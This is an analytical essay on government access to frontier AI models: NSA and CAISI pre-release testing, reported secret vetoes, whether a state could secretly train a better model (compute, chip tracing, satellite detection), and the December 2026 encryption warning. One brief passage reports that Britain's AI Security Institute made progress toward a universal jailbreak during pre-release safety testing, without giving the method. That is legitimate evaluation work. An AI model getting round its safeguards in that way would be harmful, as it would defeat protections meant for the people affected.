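On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He said the agency was having many conversations with AI companies, but did not name the companies, list the models the agency used, disclose whether anyone had given it an unreleased one, or explain what kind of access he meant. The remark is weak evidence that the NSA did not already have every model, since an agency that did would be less likely to speak of wanting them. But Kosiba may have meant that the NSA wanted more copies, better terms or access to future models.

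The White House has also told developers that the testing programme will not cover open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The NSA gets access to such a model at the same time as the public, unless the developer gives the agency a private copy first.

### Who tests models before release

Governments were examining unreleased models before Trump signed the June order. In the United States, most of this work has gone through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with its predecessor in August 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by spring 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

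The announcement is good evidence for early access because it is official and the companies took part openly. But it doesn't show outsiders how early the testers saw each model or whether any other agency could use it. The forty evaluations may also cover fewer than forty models, since testers may examine several versions of the same one.

Britain has a similar body, the AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers the institute's tests of hacking ability, safeguards and model behaviour. In brief testing before the launch, the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a way to get round a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. British intelligence officials have been more open than American ones about using such a body to get models. According to Axios, the NSA's British counterparts have said they had access to Mythos Preview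 through the institute.

Anthropic gives outside evaluators different versions of a model to test, sometimes including one that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It does not say which evaluators get which version, so a government tester could have a less restricted model than the NSA's ordinary users, at least for a few weeks.

Outsiders may soon learn less about this testing. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), dated June 26, cites reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are right, the end of publication would resemble the silence in the physics journals in 1940, but it would be weak evidence of a secret breakthrough, because the White House was moving decisions about dangerous models to the NSA at the time, and intelligence agencies routinely keep their test results secret.

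### Chips on classified networks

A security agency with permission to use a frontier model also needs many advanced chips to run it for thousands of analysts, and those chips must be inside facilities approved for secret information.

The CIA and the NSA cannot get enough advanced chips to run the newest AI models as widely as they want on classified systems, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by AI Directory, a website that lists AI products. The summary attributes this to a worldwide shortage of advanced chips and memory. It adds that the agencies often cannot use ordinary commercial data centres, and that they can take longer than a private company to buy and approve equipment for secret work. The summary does not include the number of chips or how the newspaper's reporters got the information.

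The June directive gave officials 90 days to plan how security agencies would get "adequate access to advanced computing resources", including new high-security AI centres. The White House would have had less reason to order this if the agencies already had plenty of computing power. The directive therefore supports the short second-hand summary, which would be weak evidence on its own.

The shortage bears on two of the four claims in the wider debate. An agency that cannot run commercial models for its own staff is unlikely to be training a better one on the same networks. It could have caused the shortage by reserving chips for a secret project, but the project would need a very large number of them. The shortage also makes it less likely that early access quickly leads to widespread use. The NSA could test a model weeks before the public sees it and still be unable to give it to most of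 its analysts until much later.

### The reported secret vetoes

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, December 6, 2026) described a more powerful government role. VandeHei wrote that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. He compared this to a "secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He also reported that the administration had asked companies to pause some AI research on encryption.

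VandeHei, who writes for Axios, did not name the rejected models, say when the government had intervened or identify his sources. He said he learned this while travelling between Washington and San Francisco that week, which suggests he spoke to both officials and companies. He wrote that it was not entirely clear why the administration kept this role quiet.

"Rejected" and "pulled back" could describe very different events. The government might have forbidden a release, asked for stronger safeguards, delayed a launch by a few days or persuaded a company to limit who could use a model. Two of the "several" models could be Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were subject to a well-known order, and that would leave fewer secret cases than "several" suggests.

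VandeHei also overstated his case when he wrote that the NSA was the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. He may have meant that only the NSA could do the most sensitive tests of hacking and code-breaking, which is more plausible.

The NSA responded within two days. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the agency disputed the claim about encryption research. But the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow that research, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A general denial of slowing AI does not rule out such requests. An official could honestly believe that asking for a month's delay to fix a safeguard does not slow AI in any important sense.

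### A dependent customer

On one reading, the government is a privileged customer. It sees many models early, sometimes gets versions with fewer restrictions, and can negotiate terms nobody else would get. But it relies on companies to build the models, and often to run them.

This reading explains most of the well-documented facts. The White House told agencies to catch up with the public. Parts of the NSA lost access to a model they wanted to use. Federal customers received GPT-5.6 after everybody else because a service has to meet government security rules before offices can buy it. That delay only applies to ordinary federal use, and it doesn't rule out earlier tests by CAISI or the NSA.

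The NSA's privileges were also less exclusive than they sound, because Mythos Preview went to dozens of organisations. One of the named partners was Google, which competes with Anthropic, so for part of the spring Google had the same restricted model as the NSA. The NSA may have had better terms or used the model in ways that Google could not, but there is no public evidence that it had a more capable version.

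The main weakness of this reading is that it relies on what the government and companies chose to reveal. If a company had given the NSA exclusive use of a secret model, the purchasing rules and the service for federal offices would look the same. The loss of Mythos 5 is harder to reconcile with such an arrangement, but the NSA could have had an exclusive model from another company and still wanted Anthropic's.

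### A hidden gatekeeper

On the other reading, the government controls which models reach the public. The June order against Anthropic is much better evidence for this than the December report. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order came in a letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, which gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government had learned of a narrow jailbreak, in which a user asked Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. It said other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak.

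Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government has not published the letter, so the only explanation of its motive comes from Anthropic. There is no doubt that the order existed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an unnamed US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it, and Anthropic turned off two expensive products the same day.

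Only ten days earlier, on June 2, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing system. The two actions are legally compatible because the order didn't change agencies' powers under other laws. But companies learned that the government could remove a model from the market within hours. They will probably take an informal request to delay their next model seriously, even though the testing programme is voluntary.

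Much of that programme is secret. The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was ready, but would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others discussed it at the White House the next day. Fortune reported that they agreed to it, but that the public would not learn which models it covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

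This kind of secrecy would make hidden vetoes possible, but it isn't evidence that there have been any. Officials would want to keep the thresholds of a hacking test secret even if they had vetoed nothing, because rivals could use them to learn what the NSA considers dangerous.

Companies drop models before launch because they are too expensive, disappointing or already out of date, so CAISI's tests of unreleased models are poor evidence that the government rejected any of them. Mythos Preview is the year's best-known withheld model, and Anthropic said the decision was its own and published its reasons.

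The companies' silence is weak evidence that officials haven't intervened privately. When the government removed Fable 5, Anthropic had to explain to its customers why the model had stopped working, and it complained publicly the same evening. If officials had objected to a model that nobody outside knew about, the company would have had nothing to explain and good reason to stay on friendly terms with the people who would examine its next model. An intervention against a released model is therefore almost certain to become known, while objections to an unreleased one could remain hidden for a long time.

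Suppose that, before VandeHei's report, there was about an even chance that the government had privately delayed or stopped at least one unreleased model. That seems reasonable, since the administration had already publicly removed two models. If such a report is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 75%. The NSA's response hardly changes this, because the agency would probably have issued a similar statement either way.

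The evidence that the government routinely decides which models are released is much weaker. Routine control would require a steady flow of models, officials who examined them all and companies that kept obeying without a public dispute. VandeHei himself wrote only that the NSA "occasionally" slows models, and Kosiba spoke in August as if the agency were still arranging access. The programme could have grown quickly since then, but no named official or company has said so.

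Both readings can be true, since the government can depend on a company for its best AI and still have the legal power to stop that company from selling it. Neither reading implies that the government has a better model than the developer, whose staff can normally keep using a model even if officials block its release. A secret veto would widen the gap between the public and everyone who has early access. The 15 weeks between Anthropic's first use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 would then be a poor guide to the longest delays, because a model the government had secretly blocked would have no release date, and its delay couldn't be measured.

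## Could a government secretly build its own frontier AI?

To be ahead of AI companies, a government would have to train a better model itself, not just get early access to theirs. Some people believe that the United States has done so. This belief seems most common among people who do not work in AI, while those who do mostly assume that companies trained the smartest models in existence.

In online arguments, believers tend to cite past secret programmes, classified budgets and unsourced second-hand stories. Sceptics reply that nobody could hide the chips, data centres, money and specialists that the work requires. A government could buy chips from the same suppliers as everybody else, so the sceptics who say it would have to spend a trillion dollars or build its own chip factories are wrong. The strength of the sceptics' argument about secrecy depends on how large the project would have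 to be.

### The size of a frontier training run

Companies seldom say how much computing they use to train a model. The largest training run known to Epoch AI was for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a model on that trend would use about ten times as much in December 2026, or 5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The largest actual run of late 2026 is probably between these two figures.

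One Nvidia H100 chip can do at most about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, by the measure Epoch AI uses. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes they average a third of that rate. One H100 would then do about 5.7 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 100 days, and training Grok 4 in that time would take about 88,000 of them.

The table estimates power needs from the newest large site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which has overtaken New Carlisle as the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's records. Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.475 million H100s, and its computing hardware draws 1,246 megawatts, or about 845 watts per H100-equivalent. For capital cost, the table uses Epoch AI's assumption of $38 billion per gigawatt.

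| Training run | Length | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Cost of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100 days | 88,000 | 74 MW | $2.8 billion |
| Grok 4 | 9 months | 32,000 | 27 MW | $1 billion |
| On trend for December 2026 | 100 days | 880,000 | 740 MW | $28 billion |
| On trend for December 2026 | 9 months | 320,000 | 270 MW | $10 billion |

Cooling and other overheads would add 20 to 50% to the power. The table stops at nine months because Epoch AI sees economic reasons to avoid longer runs. A developer who waits can use better chips and methods, so a very slow run may be out of date before it ends. Epoch AI's estimates for individual models, charted in Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, provide a rough check. They put the highest power draw of any run so far at over 100 megawatts, which is closer to the Grok 4 figures than to the trend.

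These figures cover only the final training run. Most of a company's research computing goes to experiments, which a secret project would also need. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers were each using between 615,000 (SpaceXAI) and 1.74 million (OpenAI) H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. About half of OpenAI's 2025 computing went to serving its roughly one billion users, which a secret project could skip. The other half would be about 870,000 H100-equivalents, almost the same as the fast version of the trend-sized run. OpenAI planned to roughly triple its spending on computing in 2026, so matching its research would take more now.

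A government would also have to keep expanding its computing capacity. Epoch AI expects the power used by the largest training runs to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 a year, reaching 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030. One large secret purchase might let an agency match the companies for a few months, but the agency would fall behind again unless it made another.

### Chips without a known owner

A government building its own frontier AI would need chips that somebody must have bought, so outsiders might be able to detect the project by looking for missing chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how many could be missing. It puts the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, apparently counted in H100-equivalents.

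| Share of the world's frontier AI chips | Number |
|---|---|
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 million |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 million |
| **Total** | **20.2 million** |

Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of these chips. The other 85% were not necessarily hidden, since most belonged to companies such as Google and Microsoft and nobody had yet worked out which buildings they were in. The located share has since risen to 46%, at 99 sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier project, estimated that its list of more than 500 machines covered 10 to 20% of capacity.

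Some owners of the 3.36 million chips in the "other" category are also known. Epoch AI says the most important are probably "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active capacity. At about a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, it could account for about a quarter of the chips in this category. Universities, ordinary companies and the US national laboratories own some of the rest.

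Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need 9% of those chips for 100 days, so the chip count does not rule out a secret run of that size. A run as large as the trend predicts would need 88% of them for 100 days. One government would then have to own nearly every untraceable chip, which is very unlikely because many small buyers and smugglers also have some. If that larger run lasted nine months instead, it would still need about a third of the chips.

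But a government can rent chips instead of owning them. Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so its ownership figures don't show who uses them. According to Epoch AI, the five leading developers together were probably using less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Millions of chips with known owners were therefore being used for other work. Most of that was surely ordinary business, such as advertising and search, but a government agency could have rented some of the chips.

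Cloud companies already build data centres for secret work. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. It planned to start building in 2026 and to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, about the size of Colossus 2, across its Top Secret, Secret and less restricted government services. This plan is the best evidence believers have against the argument about chips. But Amazon announced it publicly, and agencies need such sites anyway to run commercial models on classified networks. The reported shortage of chips on those networks also suggests that they did not have this much capacity in 2026.

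### What a classified budget could pay for

The US government spent about $100 billion on intelligence in 2023, including military intelligence, but it publishes few details beyond the total. A site for a Grok 4-sized run would cost less than 3% of that, and officials could spread the cost over several years. A site for the faster trend-sized run would cost $28 billion, more than two and a half times the $10.5 billion that the programme containing the NSA received in 2012.

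Renting the equipment would make a single run much cheaper. If the equipment lasts five years, a 100-day run uses about an eighteenth of its life, so the run's share of the $28 billion would be about $1.5 billion, plus electricity and the cloud company's profit. An agency could afford that, but the cloud company would have to take 740 megawatts of its most sought-after equipment away from other customers for over three months, and many of its staff would notice.

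A budget of this kind could pay for one large run, but competing year after year is much more expensive. OpenAI alone committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, half the entire 2023 intelligence budget. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of the economy in early 2026, or some $430 billion a year in an economy of about $31 trillion. Companies can spend this much because they expect to earn it back from customers, while an agency would have to take the money from satellites, staff and its other work.

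In a 2024 interview, WIRED asked Gilbert Herrera, the NSA's research director, whether an agency might have developed large language models in secret, as GCHQ had developed public-key cryptography. Herrera said the NSA could not have built them, because it could not use Americans' data and because the work took tens of billions of dollars. He mentioned that Microsoft was spending about $10 billion a quarter on its computing platform. He thought only the largest cloud companies could do it, or perhaps governments that did not care about privacy.

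Herrera also said that the NSA had done research leading up to these models for more than 20 years. But he said everybody had learned from ChatGPT that enough data and computing produce surprising new abilities. It sounds as if the NSA knew the field well but did not foresee how much the models would improve simply by being made larger.

An official whose agency had a secret model would have good reason to say the same things. Still, Herrera could have declined to answer, and anyone can check what he said about money. The interview is moderate evidence that the NSA had no such model when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and weaker evidence about 2026. The limits on data may matter less now that developers train partly on text written by other models.

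### How outsiders find a data centre

Epoch AI finds data centre sites through company announcements, news reports, permits and satellite images, and sometimes by accident. Its researchers came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of a nearby Meta data centre in Ohio. After reading that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that resembled Amazon's in Indiana.

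Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment shows roughly how much computing a building can hold. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, on a Google building in Omaha and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, gives almost the same figure. But the method can produce large errors. Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, so its first estimate, 1.5 gigawatts, was unrealistic for the building. Heat-sensitive cameras on drones can help show whether a site is running.

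A large site also needs a grid connection. Grid operators plan years ahead for new demand and often publish forecasts. Unlike most users, data centres draw almost the same power day and night, so an electricity company could pick them out in its records. But other users, such as cryptocurrency mines, have a similar pattern. US officials have identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

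Permits are probably the least useful of these sources for detecting a secret government project, because a government can keep its own paperwork secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns against relying only on permits and company publications even for commercial sites, and recommends satellite images as an independent check.

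Sales records may be harder for a government to control, because few companies make the parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. An order for hundreds of thousands of chips would leave fewer for other companies, which are already short of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the survey of detection methods, recommends tracking chips over searching for secret buildings, partly because developers are learning to train one model across several sites.

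Staff could also expose a secret project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary spying among its six main ways to check what a country is doing, and treats satellite images only as a supplement. It warns that whistleblower programmes depend on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes combining all these methods with inspections and compulsory reporting. Outsiders studying the NSA cannot demand inspections or reports, so they have less chance of finding a secret project than a treaty inspector would.

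### When a site becomes too small to find

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power the equivalent of roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Below that size, the cooling equipment looks more and more like that of ordinary commercial buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. They estimate that the world has between about 1,325 and 30,000 data centres larger than one megawatt, and at most 1,325 larger than 10.

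The 10-megawatt figure is based on one study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to set a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if somebody is, outsiders cannot rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

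That range includes the 88,000 H100-equivalents needed to train Grok 4 in 100 days, so satellite images cannot rule out that a government secretly repeated the largest known training run of 2025. But the companies have had well over a year to improve on it, and a run as large as the trend predicts would need three to nine times the upper end of the range.

A site at the 10-megawatt limit could do about 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in nine months, less than a third of Grok 4's total. It would need 24 years to do the trend-sized run. The same site could match the training of DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model released in January 2025, in about a week, based on Scher and colleagues' estimate of 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The detection limit is therefore a serious problem for policing smaller AI projects, but it matters much less to whether a government has beaten the companies.

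Spreading a training run over many sites would weaken this argument, because each site could be small. But it would not reduce the number of chips, the total power or the total cost, and the sites would have to exchange huge amounts of data during training.

### Doing more with less

Believers can also argue that a government would need less computing because it has better methods. Computing clearly isn't the only thing that matters. DeepSeek-R1 used less than a hundredth of the computing that went into Grok 4. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller, and that some people think this is because it lacked improvements its rivals had made.

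This is weaker support for a secret government program than it seems, because the companies combine efficient methods with huge amounts of computing. A government with a tenth of their computing would need methods ten times as efficient to match them. With a single 10-megawatt site, its methods would have to be more than 30 times as efficient as those used for the trend-sized run. The experience with Grok 4 also suggests that a government with plenty of chips but few people who know the best methods would be less likely to succeed.

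A small government team could discover an important idea in AI without outsiders noticing. Agencies have kept mathematical ideas secret for years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a study of the improvements used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide, and nobody could detect every group of eight chips in the world.

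The team would then have to test its idea in a large model. Many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in larger ones, and some of the most important improvements of recent years give much more benefit at large scale. A code-breaker can test a new attack on a small example and be fairly sure how it will behave on a large one, but an AI researcher usually has to pay for the large experiment. The companies also employ many of the people most likely to have the same idea. The same paper estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, and an agency would be competing against most of them.

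AI itself may weaken the argument about staff. Companies are trying to automate their own research, and if they succeed, a small team with early access to a good model could do work that used to need hundreds of people. A secret project would then be easier to staff, and fewer people could leave or talk to journalists. But the companies would have the same help and more chips to run it on.

The case that governments secretly have more advanced AI is strongest for narrow models. An agency that wants to identify types of submarine by their sound, or sort through intercepted radio signals, may have recordings that no company has. It could train a small model from scratch or adapt a company's model, and could do either in an ordinary government computer room. The NSA very likely has several models that beat every public one at tasks like these. Someone who worked with such a model could honestly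 say that the government has AI the companies don't, and others could easily exaggerate the claim as they repeated it.

### How likely a secret US model is

The claim is that the US government has trained a general-purpose model better than any company's, including unreleased ones. Starting odds of 1 to 20 seem generous, since governments have rarely outspent a whole industry in secret on that industry's own specialty. A project large enough to do this would have, say, an 85% chance of being discovered through its buildings, purchases or staff. Hearing of no such project then lowers the odds to about 1 to 130.

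The government's own behaviour lowers the odds further. In June 2026 the White House told security agencies to close the gap between their AI and what the public can use, and parts of the NSA then lost access to a company's model that they evidently wanted. Together with Herrera's interview, these events seem about three times as likely if no secret model exists as if one does. That gives odds of roughly 1 to 400 that one exists, or a probability of about 0.25%. The inputs are judgements, and doubling the starting odds while assuming only a 70% chance that the project would come to light raises the result to about 1%.

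The government is much more likely to have secretly trained a general-purpose model that is as good as public models were a year or two ago, because that would take far less equipment. But such a model would be of little use to an agency that can buy better ones.

### Applying the same tests to China

China has a strong motive to build its own models, and its government can hide purchases and staff more easily than an American agency can. Its main difficulty is a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production records that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, compared with 72% in the United States. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so the state would have to supply more of the money.

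Smuggling makes China's total AI computing uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all AI computing in China, implying a total of around two million. A trend-sized training run lasting 100 days would use over 40% of that total, including chips that Chinese companies need for their own models. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese computing as lower bounds because so little information is available.

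Even smuggling leaves traces. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion in computer server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in such exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't show who received the chips, and most buyers could have been ordinary companies.

Chips made in China do not make up the shortfall. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mostly because Huawei cannot get enough fast memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's own supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

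Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what Chinese chips can do and how much outsiders can learn about a Chinese site. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, it holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and its computing hardware draws 170 megawatts. In theory, it could repeat Grok 4's training in under four months. But it uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, two and a half times as much as Colossus 2. A 100-day training run of the size the trend predicts, using such chips, would need about 1,850 megawatts and cost about $70 billion, so a Chinese project using Chinese chips would be larger and easier to see than an American one.

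Epoch AI followed the Chinese site at Horinger from the first land clearing in October 2023. It judged that one building was operating because blurred colours over the cooling fans showed that they were turning, and water vapour later appeared above the towers. At another building, parked cars were part of the evidence. Outsiders can therefore watch a known Chinese site closely. Horinger is weaker evidence that they would find a secret one, because an official ceremony marked the start of construction there and a local government later announced progress.

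The chance that China secretly has a model better than the American companies' best also seems well below 1%. Outsiders would be less likely to notice the project, but the government would start with far fewer chips. The Chinese state is more likely to have a model better than any that China's own companies have released, because it could get an unreleased one just by asking one of them.

### What should change this estimate

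Some new facts would be much more informative than others. The multipliers below are rough likelihood ratios for the claim that the US government has a secret frontier model.

| Observation | Multiplier | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| An unnamed official or a friend of a friend says the model exists | 1 to 1.5 | Rumours spread either way, and people confuse early access with building a model |
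| A cloud company opens a classified site of several hundred megawatts | 2 | Agencies need chips to run commercial models |
| Published intelligence spending jumps by $20 billion or more in a year | 3 | New satellites, a war, or large contracts with AI companies |
| The number of chips sold but not traced rises by several hundred thousand | 3 | Smuggling, slow installation or mistakes in the estimates |
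| Security agencies stop trying to get companies' newest models | 4 | Private contracts may already give them everything they want |
| A guarded government site of 500 megawatts or more appears, with no known tenant | 8 | A secret customer running somebody else's model |
| Dozens of experts in training large models leave their jobs within months and drop out of sight | 10 | A new company that has not announced itself |
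| Somebody leaks detailed records of the training run, and others confirm that they are genuine | 100 or more | A very good forgery, or a company's project under a government contract |

If the experts disappeared, odds of 1 to 400 would rise to 1 to 40, a probability of about 2.4%. If a large guarded site then appeared, the odds would rise to 1 to 5, or about 17%. But both signals would have the same innocent explanation if the government had hired the experts to run commercial models at the new site, so the site should multiply the odds by less than eight.

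The experts' departure deserves a high multiplier partly because the government's need to run other people's models would not easily explain it. Running a finished model takes engineers and many chips, but not dozens of the few people who know how to train a new one. A change in what those people do could also be an early sign, since a project would have to hire them before it could make good use of a 740-megawatt site.

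## The encryption warning of December 2026

On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that AI companies had privately told the government about discoveries affecting some of the encryption in use. It told the operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. A few people can keep a mathematical discovery secret, so the arguments about chips and data centres barely apply here. In this case, however, the companies made the discoveries.

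By December 8, neither the government nor the companies had officially named an affected algorithm. Outsiders tried to identify it from the NSA's wording and from what well-informed companies did next. Their evidence makes it very likely that elliptic curves of about 256 bits are weaker than people thought. There is much less evidence that the NSA had known this for years.

### How the warning came about

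Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies confirmed this in a joint statement on December 5 and said they had promptly told the government (Anthropic, 2026). The flaws were in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. The companies kept their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

By then, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to two unnamed people cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) quotes an earlier article from The Information, a technology news site, which reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography,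 because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He mentioned factoring and discrete logarithms, the problems whose difficulty protects RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Not disclosed | Anthropic and OpenAI find weaknesses and tell the government | The companies' statement |
| October | Anthropic pauses its research on cryptography | One unnamed source |
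| November | Google's research on cryptography almost stops | Two unnamed sources |
| November 30 | The Information reports that OpenAI has told researchers to stop | News report |
| December 2 | The NSA urges an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography | Official documents |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that unreleased models found the weaknesses | The companies' statement |
| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA may require security clearances and a first look at findings | Two unnamed sources |

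If Anthropic paused because of what it had found, the government probably knew about the discovery for at least a month before it warned the public. On December 8, Barrett reported that the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked for a pause. But three news organisations had reported pauses, and two of them, Reuters and the *New York Times*, attributed the pauses to the NSA. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research. He would be unlikely to have said this if officials had stayed out of it, although he didn't confirm that they had asked anyone to stop.

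Many people confused the secret findings with a paper Anthropic published on November 30 about a theoretical quantum attack on lattices, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. The two companies said the findings were unrelated to the paper. *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers judged that the published attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic published the paper during its reported pause, so either it had finished the work earlier or the pause didn't cover everything.

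### How serious officials said it was

The NSA said in its press release that the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, the NSA, the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in a joint statement, reported by Matishak and Martin, that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". This seems at first to contradict the press release.

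The two phrases are compatible, partly because the first takes quantum computers into account as well as advances in AI, while the second covers only the advances in AI. The first was also meant for people who run classified systems. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin explains in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that the NSA worries about recorded messages because it wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, whereas he isn't worried that someone might read his Amazon purchase history in 75 years.

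The second phrase rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. It would still be accurate if a few rich organisations could carry out an expensive attack now, or if many attackers could use a cheaper one later. Anthropic and OpenAI later said that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public", which doesn't rule out an immediate threat to a government.

Information from unnamed sources of Marin Ivezic, a quantum security consultant, makes a later threat seem more likely. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him as saying that the laboratory expected to need at least six months to demonstrate the attack, which would be June 2027 at the earliest. Ivezic had not seen the work and couldn't tell how much of the delay was for mathematics, engineering, computing or decisions about what to disclose.

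Reactions varied. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed, that it was "a big deal", and that people should assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kelley, 2026) quotes a calmer remark of his, "We're not doomed". In *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, Segal (2026) wrote that people had read too much into the warnings, citing Elon Musk's statement that "older protocols are no longer secure". Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026),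 called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, responded by pointing organisations to its 2025 timetable. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) reports that the centre told those with high-value data or critical systems to finish their most important changes by January 1, 2031, and still recommended a measured approach for most others. GCHQ works closely with the NSA, and if the centre had known the details and expected a cheap attack within a year or two, it would probably have brought the date forward. The unchanged date is therefore evidence that the danger is not imminent, but only modest evidence, because the centre may not have known the details when it responded.

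NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, pointed out that this seemed to refer to the published lattice paper rather than the secret findings. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said that the secret findings didn't affect the new standards either. NIST also said it was reviewing the older standards, without naming any, and would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring them.

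### Reading the NSA's advisory

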